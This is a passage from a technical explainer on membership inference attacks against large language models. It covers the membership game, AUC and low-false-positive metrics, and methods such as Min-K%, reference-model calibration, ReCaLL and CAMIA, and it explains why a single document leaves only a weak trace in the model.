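# Why membership inference attacks on large language models perform poorly on individual documents

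## What membership inference asks and how success is measured

A membership inference attack tries to determine whether a particular piece of data was in a machine learning model's training set. The attacker has a text (or an image, or a patient record) and can query the model, called the target model, in some way. A text from the training data is a member, and any other text is a non-member. The idea predates its use on machine learning. *Membership Inference Attacks on Large-Scale Models* (Wu and Cao, 2025) traces it to genomics, where Homer and colleagues showed that an attacker could use a genetic database's published statistics to infer whether a given person's genome was in it.

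Privacy auditors want to know whether a record was in the training data because that fact alone can reveal something private. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, give the example of a model trained on the clinical records of patients with a particular disease. Anyone who learns that a person's record was in the training set also learns that the person has the disease. Copyright holders want to know whether a developer trained on their book. People who run benchmarks want to know whether the test questions leaked into the training data, since a high score may then reflect recall rather than skill. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, list all of these uses for language models. The person asking often has only one document to test.

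### The membership game

Researchers define the question precisely as a game between a challenger, who knows the training data, and an attacker, who doesn't. Most later versions are based on the game in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues, 2017). For text, the game works as follows.

1. The challenger draws a training set from a large pool of text and trains the target model on it.
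2. The challenger flips a fair coin. On heads they pick a random text from the training set, and on tails a random text from the same pool that was not in the training set.
3. The attacker receives the text and some form of access to the model, but not the result of the flip.
4. The attacker guesses "member" or "non-member".

(Yeom and colleagues let the tails draw land on a training text by accident. The version that rules this out comes from Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*. With a large pool it makes almost no difference.)

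Over many rounds, an attacker who ignores the model is right half the time, so an attack's success is measured by how far its accuracy exceeds 50%.

The test depends on drawing members and non-members from the same pool. If both come from the same distribution, the text alone gives the attacker no better than even odds, so any further gain must come from the model. Without that assumption, the result is meaningless because the attacker may only be detecting differences between the two sets of texts. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the deliberately absurd example of adding a stock phrase about a quick brown fox to the start of every training text and no other. An attacker could then score almost perfectly from the opening words, without using the model, even if the model had retained nothing. Real test sets have less obvious differences, such as when all the members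 are older than all the non-members.

The game also averages over texts, so a good average may reveal little about a single document. *Enhanced Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (Ye, Maddi and colleagues, 2021) defines variants of the game that separate average leakage from leakage about one text. If the model stays fixed while the text changes from round to round, the game measures how much this model leaks about its training set in general. Most practical evaluations take this form. If the text stays fixed while the challenger trains fresh models with and without it, the game measures how much training leaks about that text. This is closer to what the holder of a single document wants to know, but it requires training the model many times, which is usually impractical for a large language model.

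### What the attacker can see of the model

Attacks assume different levels of access to the model. With white-box access, the attacker has the model's weights and internal activations, which *Have You Ever Seen Them?* (2026) describes as rarely realistic for commercial services. With grey-box access, the attacker gets the probability that the model gives to each piece of the text, but not the weights. With black-box access, the attacker gets only the text that the model generates. In *Membership Inference on LLMs in the Wild*, Yi and Li (2026) treat this as typical of commercial models.

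An attacker who can see the model's probabilities can run the model once to compute how well it predicts a text. An attacker who sees only generated text has to sample continuations repeatedly and estimate the probabilities from the words that appear, as in *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation* (2026).

Papers define "black-box" and "grey-box" differently. Wu and Cao use "grey-box" for an attacker who knows part of the training data, and Shokri and colleagues call their attack black-box although it receives the model's full list of output probabilities.

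### How the attack began, on classifiers

Shokri and colleagues attacked classifiers, which take a record and return a probability for each label in a fixed list, such as 100 shopping styles that a customer's purchases might fit. A classifier often behaves differently on records from its training set, typically with more confidence in the right label. Without the training set, the attacker has no baseline for judging how much confidence is suspicious. Shokri and colleagues solved this with shadow models, which imitate the target. The attacker trains these models on their own data and therefore knows which records are members.

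The attacker first gathers records that resemble the target's training data. These can be real, or synthetic records built from population statistics or by querying the target. They train shadow models on these records (20 for the shopping data, 100 for an image dataset). They then query each shadow model with its own training records and an equal number of records it was not trained on, and label the outputs "in" and "out". They train a classifier, the attack model, to distinguish the two kinds of output. Finally, they send the suspect record to the target and feed the target's output to the attack model.

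Some of the results against models trained on Google's commercial service appear below. Precision is the share of records the attacker labels as members that are in fact members. Half the test records were members, so random guessing would give a precision of about 0.5.

| Task | Accuracy on training data | Accuracy on new data | Attack precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census income, 2 labels | 0.848 | 0.842 | 0.503 |
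| Purchases, 2 labels | 0.999 | 0.984 | 0.505 |
| Purchases, 20 labels | 1.000 | 0.781 | 0.590 |
| Purchases, 100 labels | 0.999 | 0.659 | 0.935 |
| Locations, 30 labels | 1.000 | 0.673 | 0.678 |

In the purchase rows, the attack improves as the gap between the two accuracies widens. That gap measures overfitting, which is how much better the model does on its training examples than on new ones from the same source. The location model overfits about as badly as the 100-label purchase model, but the attack is much less successful against it, so overfitting isn't the only cause. Shokri and colleagues also point to the number of labels and the type of model.

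Yeom and colleagues then showed that a simpler attack can work. Training lowers the model's loss, a measure of how wrong its predictions are, on the training examples, and an overfitted model has higher loss on new ones. The attacker can therefore query the model once with an example, compute the loss, and classify the example as a member if the loss is below a threshold. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images with 100 labels, this attack reached a precision of 0.874, compared with more than 0.99 for shadow models. On CIFAR-10, which has ten labels, it reached 0.694, compared with 0.72 to 0.74. On handwritten digits, where there was hardly any overfitting, neither method did much better than random guessing (0.505 and 0.517).

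They also proved a link between the two quantities. Suppose the loss can never exceed some number B, and let the attacker answer "non-member" with probability loss/B. They then say "non-member" to true non-members at a rate equal to the average loss on new data divided by B, and to members at a rate equal to the average training loss divided by B. The difference between those rates is the attacker's advantage, which is the same thing as the share of members they flag minus the share of non-members they flag:

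advantage = (average loss on new data − average loss on training data) / B

The numerator is the standard measure of overfitting. If the loss just counts mistakes, B is 1 and the advantage equals the accuracy gap, which is 0.34 for the 100-label purchase model. Overfitting therefore guarantees a leak, but a model that doesn't overfit can still leak. Yeom and colleagues built a rigged training procedure whose models predict almost as well as ordinary ones and still reveal their members to anyone with the right key. Without such tampering, a model with almost no gap gives the loss attacker almost no advantage.

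### What is different about language models

A language model has no short list of labels. It processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position it outputs a probability for every token that could come next. Its loss on a text of T tokens is the average negative logarithm of the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came:

loss(x) = −(1/T) · Σ log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁)

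Suppose a text has three tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The loss is the average of their negative log probabilities, (0.69 + 1.39 + 2.08)/3, or about 1.39, the same as if the model had given every token a probability of 1/4. A low loss means the model predicted the text well. Yeom's threshold applies to this loss unchanged. The number an attack computes for a text is called the text's membership score. Researchers have since designed more elaborate scores for language models, but most still start from the token probabilities.

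The training is another matter. Pre-training is the long first stage, in which the model learns next-token prediction from a huge general corpus, and it usually lasts about one epoch, or one pass over the data. By contrast, Shokri and colleagues allowed the purchase network they trained themselves up to 200 passes over 10,000 records. Developers also tend to deduplicate the corpus beforehand, stripping out repeated and nearly repeated documents, so any one text gets still fewer passes. (Current models go through two more stages, mid-training on selected high-quality data and post-training on instructions and feedback, as Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *OLMo-Detect*, describe. Most membership tests concern pre-training.)

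### The Pile and Pythia

Grading an attack requires knowing which documents the model was trained on, and companies rarely disclose this. Much of the evidence therefore comes from open models, and especially from one corpus and one family of models, both created in projects led by the research group EleutherAI.

The corpus is the Pile (Gao, Biderman and colleagues, 2021, *The Pile*), 825 GiB of mostly English text from 22 sources, including web pages, Wikipedia, GitHub code, biomedical papers, court opinions and the Enron emails. Gao and colleagues held out a validation set and a test set, each 0.1% of the data and drawn uniformly at random. This is nearly what the membership game requires, since chance alone decides which documents a model trains on. However, they warn that some documents may have duplicates on both sides of the split.

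*Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) describes a family of 16 models in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. One model of each size was trained on the original Pile and another on a deduplicated copy. Models trained on the same version saw the same data in the same order, and the team released 154 snapshots of each model from different points in training. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) reports that the Pythia team confirmed the Pile's validation set was not used in training.

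A researcher who marks every document in the Pile's training split as a member will still get some labels wrong. The full Pile has 334 billion tokens, but each model trained on only about 300 billion, so the standard models stopped before the end of the first pass and were not trained on roughly a tenth of the official training set. Biderman and colleagues therefore urge people to use their tool for reconstructing the exact batches. The deduplicated Pile has only 207 billion tokens, so the models trained on it made about one and a half passes. Even a single pass over the standard Pile can repeat a source, because Gao and colleagues included the sources they rated highly more than once. Wikipedia, for example, appears three times.

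These models are small and old by the standards of late 2026, but researchers still use them because so few developers publish their training data. Shi and colleagues count only OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 as open across all three stages of training.

### Scoring an attack

Turning a membership score into a decision requires a threshold. Changing the threshold changes both the true positive rate, which is the share of members the attacker flags, and the false positive rate, which is the share of non-members they wrongly flag. The usual summary is AUC, the area under the curve that plots the first rate against the second at every threshold, so it doesn't depend on a single threshold. AUC equals the chance that a random member looks more member-like than a random non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

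Five members (M) and five non-members (N) can be ranked by loss, lowest first. The table shows two invented attacks that order these ten texts differently.

| Rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack 1 | M | N | M | N | M | N | M | N | M | N |
| Attack 2 | N | M | M | M | N | N | M | N | M | N |

There are 25 ways to pair a member with a non-member. Under attack 1, the top member ranks above all five non-members, and the others rank above four, three, two and one. The member therefore ranks higher in 15 of the 25 pairs, which gives an AUC of 0.60. Under attack 2, the members rank above four, four, four, two and one non-members, which also makes 15 pairs and an AUC of 0.60.

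Although the two attacks have the same AUC, only attack 1 is useful when false accusations are unacceptable. Setting its threshold just below the first text's score catches one member in five with no false positives. Attack 2 gives its highest score to a non-member, so any threshold that avoids false positives catches no members.

Carlini and colleagues make the same point by comparing two hypothetical attacks. One identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses at random for the rest, and the other is right 50.05% of the time for everyone. Their average accuracy is the same. The second is practically worthless, but the first seriously breaches the privacy of one person in a thousand, even though its AUC is only about 0.5005.

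This happens with real models too. Carlini and colleagues trained an image classifier on half of CIFAR-10, kept the other half as non-members, and ran the loss attack, which was right for 60% of the images. Among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, which the attack rated most likely to be members, it was right only 48% of the time. It was right about all of the 1% with the highest loss, so it could reliably rule out membership for some images but could not reliably confirm it.

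Their remedy, now common, is to fix a small false positive rate, such as 1% or 0.1%, and report the true positive rate there. At a false positive rate of 1%, random guessing identifies 1% of members, so a useful attack must identify more. The measure also needs a fairly large number of texts, because with 1,000 non-members, a 1% threshold depends on the ten that look most like members. Complaints that accuracy and AUC mislead continue, most recently in *Stop using Conventional Metrics to Evaluate Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs* (Baidoo and Diboo, 2026).

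A positive verdict on a single document multiplies the odds that it was in the training data by the ratio of the true positive rate to the false positive rate. If an attack identifies 2% of members at a false positive rate of 1%, a positive verdict doubles those odds. If the odds were even beforehand, there is still a one-in-three chance that the document was not in the training data.

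## How the attacks were adapted to language models

A classifier gives the attacker one list of probabilities per record, but a language model gives one for every position in a text. For a 200-token document and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the attacker has to turn 200 lists of 50,000 probabilities each into a single membership score. There are many ways to do this, each based on a different guess about how training changes a text's probabilities.

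The original attack on classifiers relied mainly on shadow models, but attackers usually can't train these for large language models. Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, explain that the attacker would need a large sample from the pool that the training data came from, which developers often don't disclose. Even with the sample, pre-training another large model would cost too much. The likelihood ratio attack of Carlini and colleagues needs several shadow models, which Duan and colleagues describe as often intractable for large language models.

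Most attacks on pre-trained models therefore compute a score from the target model's own probabilities, sometimes also using a second model that someone else has already trained. They require grey-box access, and the ones that need the least computation run the model only once per text.

### Plain loss and Min-K%

The simplest score is the loss itself, which the attack by Yeom and colleagues uses by treating a low loss as a sign of membership. Papers often report perplexity instead, which is e raised to the power of the loss and ranks texts in the same order. The attack relies on training lowering the loss on members by more than the loss already varies between texts, but some texts are much easier to predict than others. A standard copyright notice has a low loss under any competent model, so the attack flags notices that were never in the training data. It also misses a page from a parish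 register that the model trained on, because the page is full of surnames that are hard to predict and its loss stays high.

The loss also gives every token equal weight, although many tokens (the "of" in "the United States of America", for example) are easy for any model and reveal little about membership. Shi and colleagues proposed using only the hardest tokens. Their score, Min-K% Prob, is

Min-K%(x) = −(1/|S|) · Σ log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁), summed over the tokens in S

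where S is the k% of the text's tokens with the lowest probabilities. (They leave out the minus sign. With it, a low score points to membership, as with the loss.) They tried values of k from 10 to 50 on held-out data and settled on 20. The score of a 200-token text then depends on 40 tokens, and that of a 32-token text on about six.

The assumption is that an unseen text usually contains a few words to which the model gives very low probabilities, and that a text from the training data contains fewer of them. A rare name makes a member look more like an unseen text, and the effect is larger than with the plain loss because the name is almost certain to be among the selected tokens and is averaged with fewer others. Form letters contain no surprising words, so they look like members whether or not the model trained on them.

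### Subtracting a reference model's loss

Both scores confuse a text that the model trained on with a text that is easy. One remedy is calibration, which means correcting the score for the difficulty of the text itself. The attacker runs the text through a second language model, called the reference model, and subtracts:

score(x) = loss_target(x) − loss_reference(x)

If a text is easy for every model to predict, both losses are low and their difference is near zero. If it is unusually easy for only the target model to predict, the difference is negative, which suggests that the text was in that model's training data.

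An invented example shows how much this can change. The attacker has two five-word sentences, and each word is one token. "Mayor Quillfeather opened the bridge" is a member. "Please read these terms carefully" is a non-member. The two models give the words these probabilities:

| Sentence and model | Word 1 | Word 2 | Word 3 | Word 4 | Word 5 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mayor, target | 0.10 | 0.002 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 2.07 |
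| Mayor, reference | 0.10 | 0.0002 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 2.67 |
| Terms, target | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 1.07 |
| Terms, reference | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.80 | 1.05 |

For the mayor sentence, the loss under the target model is (2.30 + 6.21 + 0.69 + 0.22 + 0.92)/5, or 2.07. With k at 20, Min-K% uses only the least likely fifth of the tokens. This sentence has five, so the score is the negative log probability of its least likely word. The three scores are as follows.

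| Score | Mayor (member) | Terms (non-member) | Looks more like a member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 2.07 | 1.07 | Terms |
| Min-K%, k = 20 | 6.21 | 2.30 | Terms |
| Loss minus reference loss | −0.60 | +0.02 | Mayor |

With a threshold of 1.5, the loss attack classifies the mayor sentence as a non-member and the sentence about terms as a member. With a threshold of −0.3, the reference attack correctly classifies the mayor sentence as a member and the sentence about terms as a non-member. Most of its signal comes from the mayor's name. The target model assigns the name a probability of only 1 in 500, but that is ten times the probability the reference model assigns.

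The correction works only if the two models would have predicted the text equally well had neither trained on it. If the reference had also trained on the mayor sentence and its probabilities matched the target's, the difference would be zero and the evidence of membership would disappear. The difference can also wrongly suggest membership. If the target trained on many other articles from the mayor's local newspaper and the reference didn't, the target will predict the name better even if the sentence is new to it.

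### Why a good reference model is hard to find

Duan and colleagues say the reference model should have trained on data from the same distribution as the target model's, but on largely different documents. These requirements conflict in practice because developers of large models tend to collect whatever they can get from the web, so a corpus similar enough to the target's is likely to contain many of the same documents.

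Duan and colleagues tried eight existing models as reference models in attacks on Pythia. The table gives the AUC for five of them when the target was the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model trained on the deduplicated Pile.

| Reference model | Wikipedia | Scientific papers (ArXiv) | Hacker News |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.514 | 0.546 | 0.534 |
| SILO, 1.4 billion parameters | 0.529 | 0.540 | 0.453 |
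| LLaMA, 7 billion | 0.546 | 0.538 | 0.545 |
| StableLM, 3 billion | 0.579 | 0.555 | 0.565 |
| Pythia, 1.4 billion | 0.517 | 0.581 | 0.561 |

No reference model is best on every dataset, and using SILO is worse than guessing on Hacker News, a discussion site. SILO's training data includes Hacker News, so it may have learned some of the members better than the target had, which would reverse the sign of the difference. Averaging the scores from all the references didn't help much. The models split text into tokens differently, so their losses aren't directly comparable.

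StableLM was the best reference model overall, although its training data includes the Pile. Duan and colleagues speculate that this overlap matters less than expected because StableLM trained on so much other text. In their explanation, StableLM predicts new documents about as well as the target does, while a large target may overfit some of its training documents and predict those better than StableLM does. StableLM was a much worse reference when they attacked OLMo, a different family of open models.

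An attacker may also use a smaller model from the target's own family, as Shi and colleagues did when they paired LLaMA-65B with LLaMA-7B. The two models share nearly everything, including their training documents, so the comparison works only if the smaller model has memorised less of those documents.

Researchers can try eight reference models and keep the best because they know which texts are members, but someone with one document and no labels can't tell which reference model is working. *RECALL* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2024) says that such a search takes substantial resources and may not be feasible in practice. *Membership Inference Attacks against Fine-tuned Large Language Models via Self-prompt Calibration* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) argues that the success of reference-based attacks on fine-tuned models depends heavily on having reference data that closely resembles the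 training set.

### Compressed size as a measure of difficulty

Zlib, a general-purpose compression program, offers a cheaper correction. It shortens a file mainly by replacing repeated strings with pointers to earlier copies, so repetitive text compresses to fewer bytes. The score divides the loss by the compressed size:

score(x) = loss(x) / zlib(x)

Here zlib(x) is the number of bytes after compression. A notice that repeats one line 20 times has a low loss, but it also has a small compressed size, so its score is no longer unusually low. The attack uses compressed size to estimate how hard the text is for a language model, but this estimate is often poor because zlib has no built-in information about English or the world. The opening of the US Constitution has little repetition and compresses poorly, yet almost any language model predicts it well. Its score is therefore low even under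 models that never trained on the particular page the attacker holds.

The formula's score also depends on length, because loss is an average per token while the compressed size grows with the whole text. A long document therefore gets a lower score than a short one of the same difficulty, so fair comparisons need texts of similar length. Duan and colleagues limit the problem by taking documents of more than 100 words and cutting them to at most 200.

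Another correction on the same principle compares a text's perplexity with that of the same text in lowercase. It assumes that if the model trained on the text, removing the original capitals will raise the perplexity, so the method cannot work on text that was already in lowercase.

### Comparing a text with altered copies

Mattern, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2023), in *Membership Inference Attacks against Language Models via Neighbourhood Comparison*, replace the reference model with reference texts. The attacker makes n slightly altered copies of the document, called neighbours, and compares the loss on the original with the average loss on the copies:

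score(x) = loss(x) − (1/n) · Σ loss(x̃ᵢ)

Duan and colleagues' version of the attack uses BERT, an older model that fills in blanks, to replace about 5% of the tokens with plausible alternatives. "The committee approved the budget" might become "The committee approved the proposal". If the target model trained on the original sentence, its loss should be distinctly lower on the original than on the copies, so a score well below zero points to membership. The attack requires n extra runs of the target model, one for each copy, plus the computation needed to make the copies.

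The neighbourhood attack assumes that the copies it makes by substituting words are as natural as the original, so that only training can explain a gap in loss. This assumption fails for proverbs. Any change to "a stitch in time saves nine" makes it less likely under every model, including models that never trained on the document in which the attacker found it. Ordinary prose has the same problem to a lesser degree. Duan and colleagues altered members in this way and applied the loss attack at a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of ordinary non-members. It flagged only 2.5% of the altered scientific papers and 2.3% of the altered Wikipedia articles. The attack therefore flagged altered members less often than ordinary non-members, which suggests that the substitutions themselves raise the loss.

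Text written by a language model is another likely source of error. Shi and colleagues point out that the neighbour comparison is identical to DetectGPT, a method for detecting machine-written text. A low loss relative to the neighbours could therefore mean that a similar model wrote the text, even if the target never trained on it.

### Min-K%++

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Min-K%++*, calibrate each token separately, using only the target model. They compare the log probability of the actual token with the log probabilities of all the tokens that could have stood in its place:

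sₜ = (log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁) − μₜ) / σₜ

Here μₜ is the probability-weighted average of the log probabilities of all tokens in the vocabulary, and σₜ is their standard deviation, weighted in the same way. The text's score is the average of the lowest k% of its sₜ values. A high score now suggests membership.

The comparison matters because a token with probability 0.2 can be the most likely token in one context and far behind another token in a different context. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a vocabulary of ten tokens, and the numbers here are added to work through a similar case. In the first context, the actual token has probability 0.2 and the other nine share the rest equally, at about 0.09 each, so the actual token is the most likely. Its log probability is −1.61, μ is −2.26 and σ is 0.32, so s is (−1.61 + 2.26)/0.32, or about 2.0. In the second context, the actual token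 again has probability 0.2, but one other token has 0.72 and the remaining eight have 0.01 each. Here μ is −0.93 and σ is 1.20, so s is about −0.57. Loss and Min-K% treat the two tokens alike, while Min-K%++ counts the first as a sign of membership and the second as a sign against it.

Zhang and colleagues also give a theoretical motivation. For models of continuous data, such as images, they argue that training to maximise likelihood tends to place training examples at or near local peaks of the learned distribution, so a small change to any one dimension makes an example less likely. They checked this on an image generator and found that altering single pixels of training images lowered the images' likelihood. The argument extends to language only by analogy, because tokens are discrete and cannot be changed by small amounts. They also tested only training images, and unseen natural images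 might lie at or near peaks too.

The attack therefore assumes that a token from the training data will usually be among those the model rates most probable in its context. This assumption fails for a rare surname. After "the defendant, Mr", the model will give common names a higher probability even if it trained on the document once. The assumption also fails for bland prose, because a non-member that always uses the most ordinary word will score highly throughout. Boilerplate distorts this score less than it distorts the plain loss. If a token has probability 0.99 and the rest of the vocabulary shares the remainder equally, s is only 0.1, so a near-certain token adds little to the score. For the same reason, a token that the model has memorised almost perfectly also adds little.

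Min-K%++ needs more access to the model than the plain loss does. The attacker must have the full probability distribution over the next token at each position, rather than only the probability of the token that appears in the text.

Later scores use similar ingredients. *Gap-K%* (2026) measures the gap between the actual token and the model's top prediction. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) plots texts by loss and by predictive entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, and follows them as continued training repeats them up to 16 times. (Entropy is the μ of Min-K%++ with its sign reversed.)

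### ReCaLL and the effect of a prefix

The loss on a text depends on what comes before it, and Xie and colleagues use this. They put a prefix P, made of texts known to be non-members, in front of the document, and measure how the loss changes:

ReCaLL(x) = loss(x | P) / loss(x)

The loss in the numerator covers only the tokens of x. A document whose loss rises from 2.0 alone to 2.2 after the prefix scores 1.10, while one whose loss rises only from 2.0 to 2.04 scores 1.02. Xie and colleagues found that members tend to score higher. They suggest that a prefix acts somewhat like a little extra training, in that unfamiliar text in the context disturbs predictions the model had memorised. On this account, the loss rises less for non-members because the model has memorised less of them.

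The attacker needs no reference model but does need some known non-members. Xie and colleagues suggest using texts published after the model's training data ends, or newly generated ones. In their main experiments, they removed 12 texts from the test set to use as prefix candidates, tried prefixes of one to 12 texts, and reported the best result.

The choice of prefix has a large effect on the AUC. Xie and colleagues tested Pythia-12B on 32-token excerpts from WikiMIA, a test set of Wikipedia event pages in which the members are old and the non-members are recent. The AUC was 0.88 with a prefix from the test set's own non-members, 0.83 with other Wikipedia pages from after the cutoff, 0.73 with recent scientific papers, and 0.72 with recent code. All of these prefixes consist of non-members, so non-membership alone can't explain the differences.

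ReCaLL assumes that, apart from any effect of training, the prefix is equally related to members and non-members. When this assumption is false, the score measures resemblance to the prefix. For instance, a prefix of court opinions makes another court opinion easier to predict, but not a recipe. The recipe then gets a higher score and looks more like a member than the opinion does, even if the model trained on neither.

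*Con-ReCall* extends the idea by contrasting the effects of two prefixes, one made of members and one of non-members. An attacker must therefore already know some of the training data to use it.

### CAMIA and the course of the loss

All the scores so far reduce a text to an average of some kind, which discards the order of the tokens. *Context-Aware Membership Inference Attacks against Pre-trained Large Language Models* (Chang, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) presents CAMIA, an attack that instead applies statistical tests to how perplexity changes over parts of a text.

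Brave, the browser company where three of CAMIA's creators work, explains the reasoning behind the attack in *Membership Privacy Risks in LLMs*. A model can predict the next word without having memorised anything if the preceding words make it obvious, for example through repetition, so a confident correct prediction is better evidence of recall when the preceding words leave the next one open. CAMIA therefore measures how quickly the model's uncertainty falls as the text goes on, and adjusts for text that becomes predictable by repeating itself.

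A simplified version uses only the negative log probabilities of successive tokens. Suppose they are 5, 4, 2, 1, 0.5, 0.5 in one text and 2, 2.5, 2, 2, 2.5, 2 in another. Both sets add up to 13, so the two texts have the same loss. A straight line fitted to the values falls by about 0.97 per token in the first text and is flat in the second. We would expect a steep fall if the opening words were enough for the model to recall the rest.

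Some attacks rely on the assumption that if a model's loss falls over the course of a document, the model is recalling the text from training. But the loss can also fall on a standard tenancy agreement that wasn't in the training data, because the agreement opens with names and an address that no model could guess and continues with clauses that any model predicts well. Adjusting for repetition within the text doesn't correct for this, since the clauses don't repeat each other.

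### Attacks that use attention and gradients

Some attacks from 2026 use the model's internals, not just its output probabilities. They need white-box access, which in practice means an open-weight model or the developer's cooperation.

*AttenMIA* (Zaree, Al Mamun and colleagues, 2026) uses attention patterns. Most language models are transformers, which process text in layers that each contain several attention heads. For every token, a head distributes a total weight of 1 over that token and the earlier ones, and these weights determine how much information the head takes from each. Zaree and colleagues expected the weights to be more concentrated, and to change more regularly from layer to layer, when the model processes a member.

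Their measures of the changes include the correlation between a head's weights in one layer and those in the next, and how far the centre of attention moves between layers. If a head puts half its weight on token 2 and half on token 10, the centre is at 6. They also drop tokens, replace tokens or add an unrelated prefix, and measure how much the weights shift. A small neural network then learns from labelled members and non-members how to combine these measurements.

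The attacker needs labelled examples as well as the model's weights. Duan and colleagues mostly left such attacks out of their tests because labelled examples are hard to guarantee in practice. Zaree and colleagues are also inconsistent about why the attack works. They write in one place that altering the text shifts attention more for members, and in another that attention stays more stable for members. The network can work in either case because it learns from the labels whether members' attention shifts more or less.

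AttenMIA was tested on WikiMIA with five models of 6.9 to 66 billion parameters, and on MIMIR, the collection that Duan and colleagues built from the Pile, with Pythia models of 1.4 to 6.9 billion. On 32-token WikiMIA excerpts, the version of the attack without altered texts had an average AUC of 0.99. On MIMIR, the version with altered texts had an average AUC of 0.87 against the largest of these Pythia models, ranging from 0.71 on web pages to 1.0 on code and mathematics.

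MIMIR has several versions, which differ in how much wording the non-members may share with the training data. Zaree and colleagues don't say which version they used. They got an AUC of 0.70 with plain perplexity on biomedical papers. Xie and colleagues, who used a lightly filtered version, got 0.51 with the loss attack on the same model and data source.

Ranjan, Grover and colleagues (2026), in *G-Drift MIA*, use gradients, which give the direction in which each weight would have to move to change the loss on a text. Ordinary training moves the weights so as to lower the loss. G-Drift takes one small step the other way:

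θ′ = θ + η · ∇loss(x, y)

Here θ is the model's weights, η is the step size (0.01), x is a question and y is its answer. The attacker runs the question through the model before and after the step, each time recording the loss on the answer's first token, that token's raw score (or logit), and the position of the model's last internal state along a fixed random direction. These make six measurements, and the seventh is the total distance that the internal state moved. A logistic regression, a simple classifier trained on labelled examples, combines the seven into a prediction of membership.

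Movement along the random direction separated members from non-members best. On a scale from 0 to 1, it averaged 0.33 for members and 0.51 for non-members with a Llama model on WikiMIA. The change in loss was almost identical for the two groups, at 0.302 and 0.300. However, most of the attack's success didn't depend on the step, since removing every measurement taken after it lowered the AUC only from 0.960 to 0.950.

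G-Drift's test also differs from the others in what counts as a member. Ranjan and colleagues fine-tuned three models of roughly 1 to 4 billion parameters on the member questions and answers "to induce strong memorization". The AUCs of 0.90 to nearly 1.0 therefore measure how well G-Drift detects text from recent, deliberate fine-tuning, and are little evidence of how well it would detect a document from pre-training. The questions came from WikiMIA and two other sets, World Facts and Real Authors, with 500 members and 500 non-members in each. The non-members were either questions about events after the end of the model's training data or questions paired with plausible wrong answers.

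*From Unfamiliar to Familiar* (2026) also uses gradients, but aims at pre-training data.

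## Why one document leaves a weak trace in the model

All of these attacks rely on training having changed how well the model predicts the text. The size of that change is the text's trace. To define it, imagine training the model many times with text x in the training data and many times without it, varying the random starting weights and the order of the data in the same way each time:

trace(x) = average loss(x) of models trained without x − average loss(x) of models trained with x

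If a letter has an average loss per token of 2.31 under models that never trained on it and 2.30 under models that did, its trace is 0.01. A standard notice with a loss of 0.40 in both cases has a trace of zero.

*Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* calls this difference counterfactual memorisation and defines it for a single model rather than as an average over many. Nobody can observe it directly, because a given model either trained on the text or didn't. Attackers therefore use corrections, such as a reference model, the text's compressed size, or a set of altered copies, to try to estimate how well the model would predict the text if it hadn't trained on it.

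### One text among billions

Pythia's training took 143,000 steps. Each step processed a batch of 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens and adjusted the weights slightly to reduce the average loss on that batch. A 200-token document makes up about a ten-thousandth of one batch. The whole run covers 300 billion tokens, which is 1.5 billion times the length of that document.

A standard approximation called an influence function estimates how the final weights would change if one text were missing. Applied to the loss on that same text, it gives

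trace(x) ≈ (1/N) · gᵀH⁻¹g

where N is the number of training texts, g is the gradient of the loss on x, and H describes how sharply the training loss curves around the final weights. If the other factors stay the same, doubling the number of texts halves the trace, and including a text m times multiplies it by roughly m. The approximation assumes a convex loss and a model that has finished converging, and language models satisfy neither condition, so it is only a rough guide. The trace is smaller still when other documents share much of the text's wording, since the model then learns to predict that wording anyway.

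Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, tested the effect of repetition. They trained models of 1 and 8 billion parameters on 100 or 500 billion tokens of web text, into which they had inserted book passages, made-up biographies and benchmark questions. They randomly assigned each text to be inserted 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, and removed matching web documents to keep the counts accurate. The table gives the AUC of the plain loss attack on the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens, with the texts inserted zero times as non-members.

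| Copies in the training data | Passages from little-read books | Biographies | Benchmark questions (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.539 | 0.538 | 0.529 |
| 4 | 0.556 | 0.652 | 0.628 |
| 16 | 0.732 | 0.897 | 0.857 |
| 64 | 0.996 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 256 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Min-K%++ did somewhat better than the plain loss on texts with one copy, at 0.545 to 0.580. It did worse on texts with 256 copies, at 0.949 to 0.986, probably because near-certain tokens add little to its score.

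On nearly every test, the inserted texts left a weaker trace in the model trained on 500 billion tokens than in the one trained on 100 billion. Wei and colleagues conclude that the strength of the trace depends on how often a text appears relative to the size of the whole corpus, as the ratio m/N also suggests.

### Attack success over the course of training

Duan and colleagues looked for the effect of data size within single training runs by attacking snapshots of the Pythia models trained on the deduplicated Pile. They took snapshots at step 1,000, every 5,000 steps up to 95,000, and at step 99,000, close to the end of the first epoch. For each snapshot, they drew 1,000 new members from the 100 most recent training steps and used the same 1,000 non-members.

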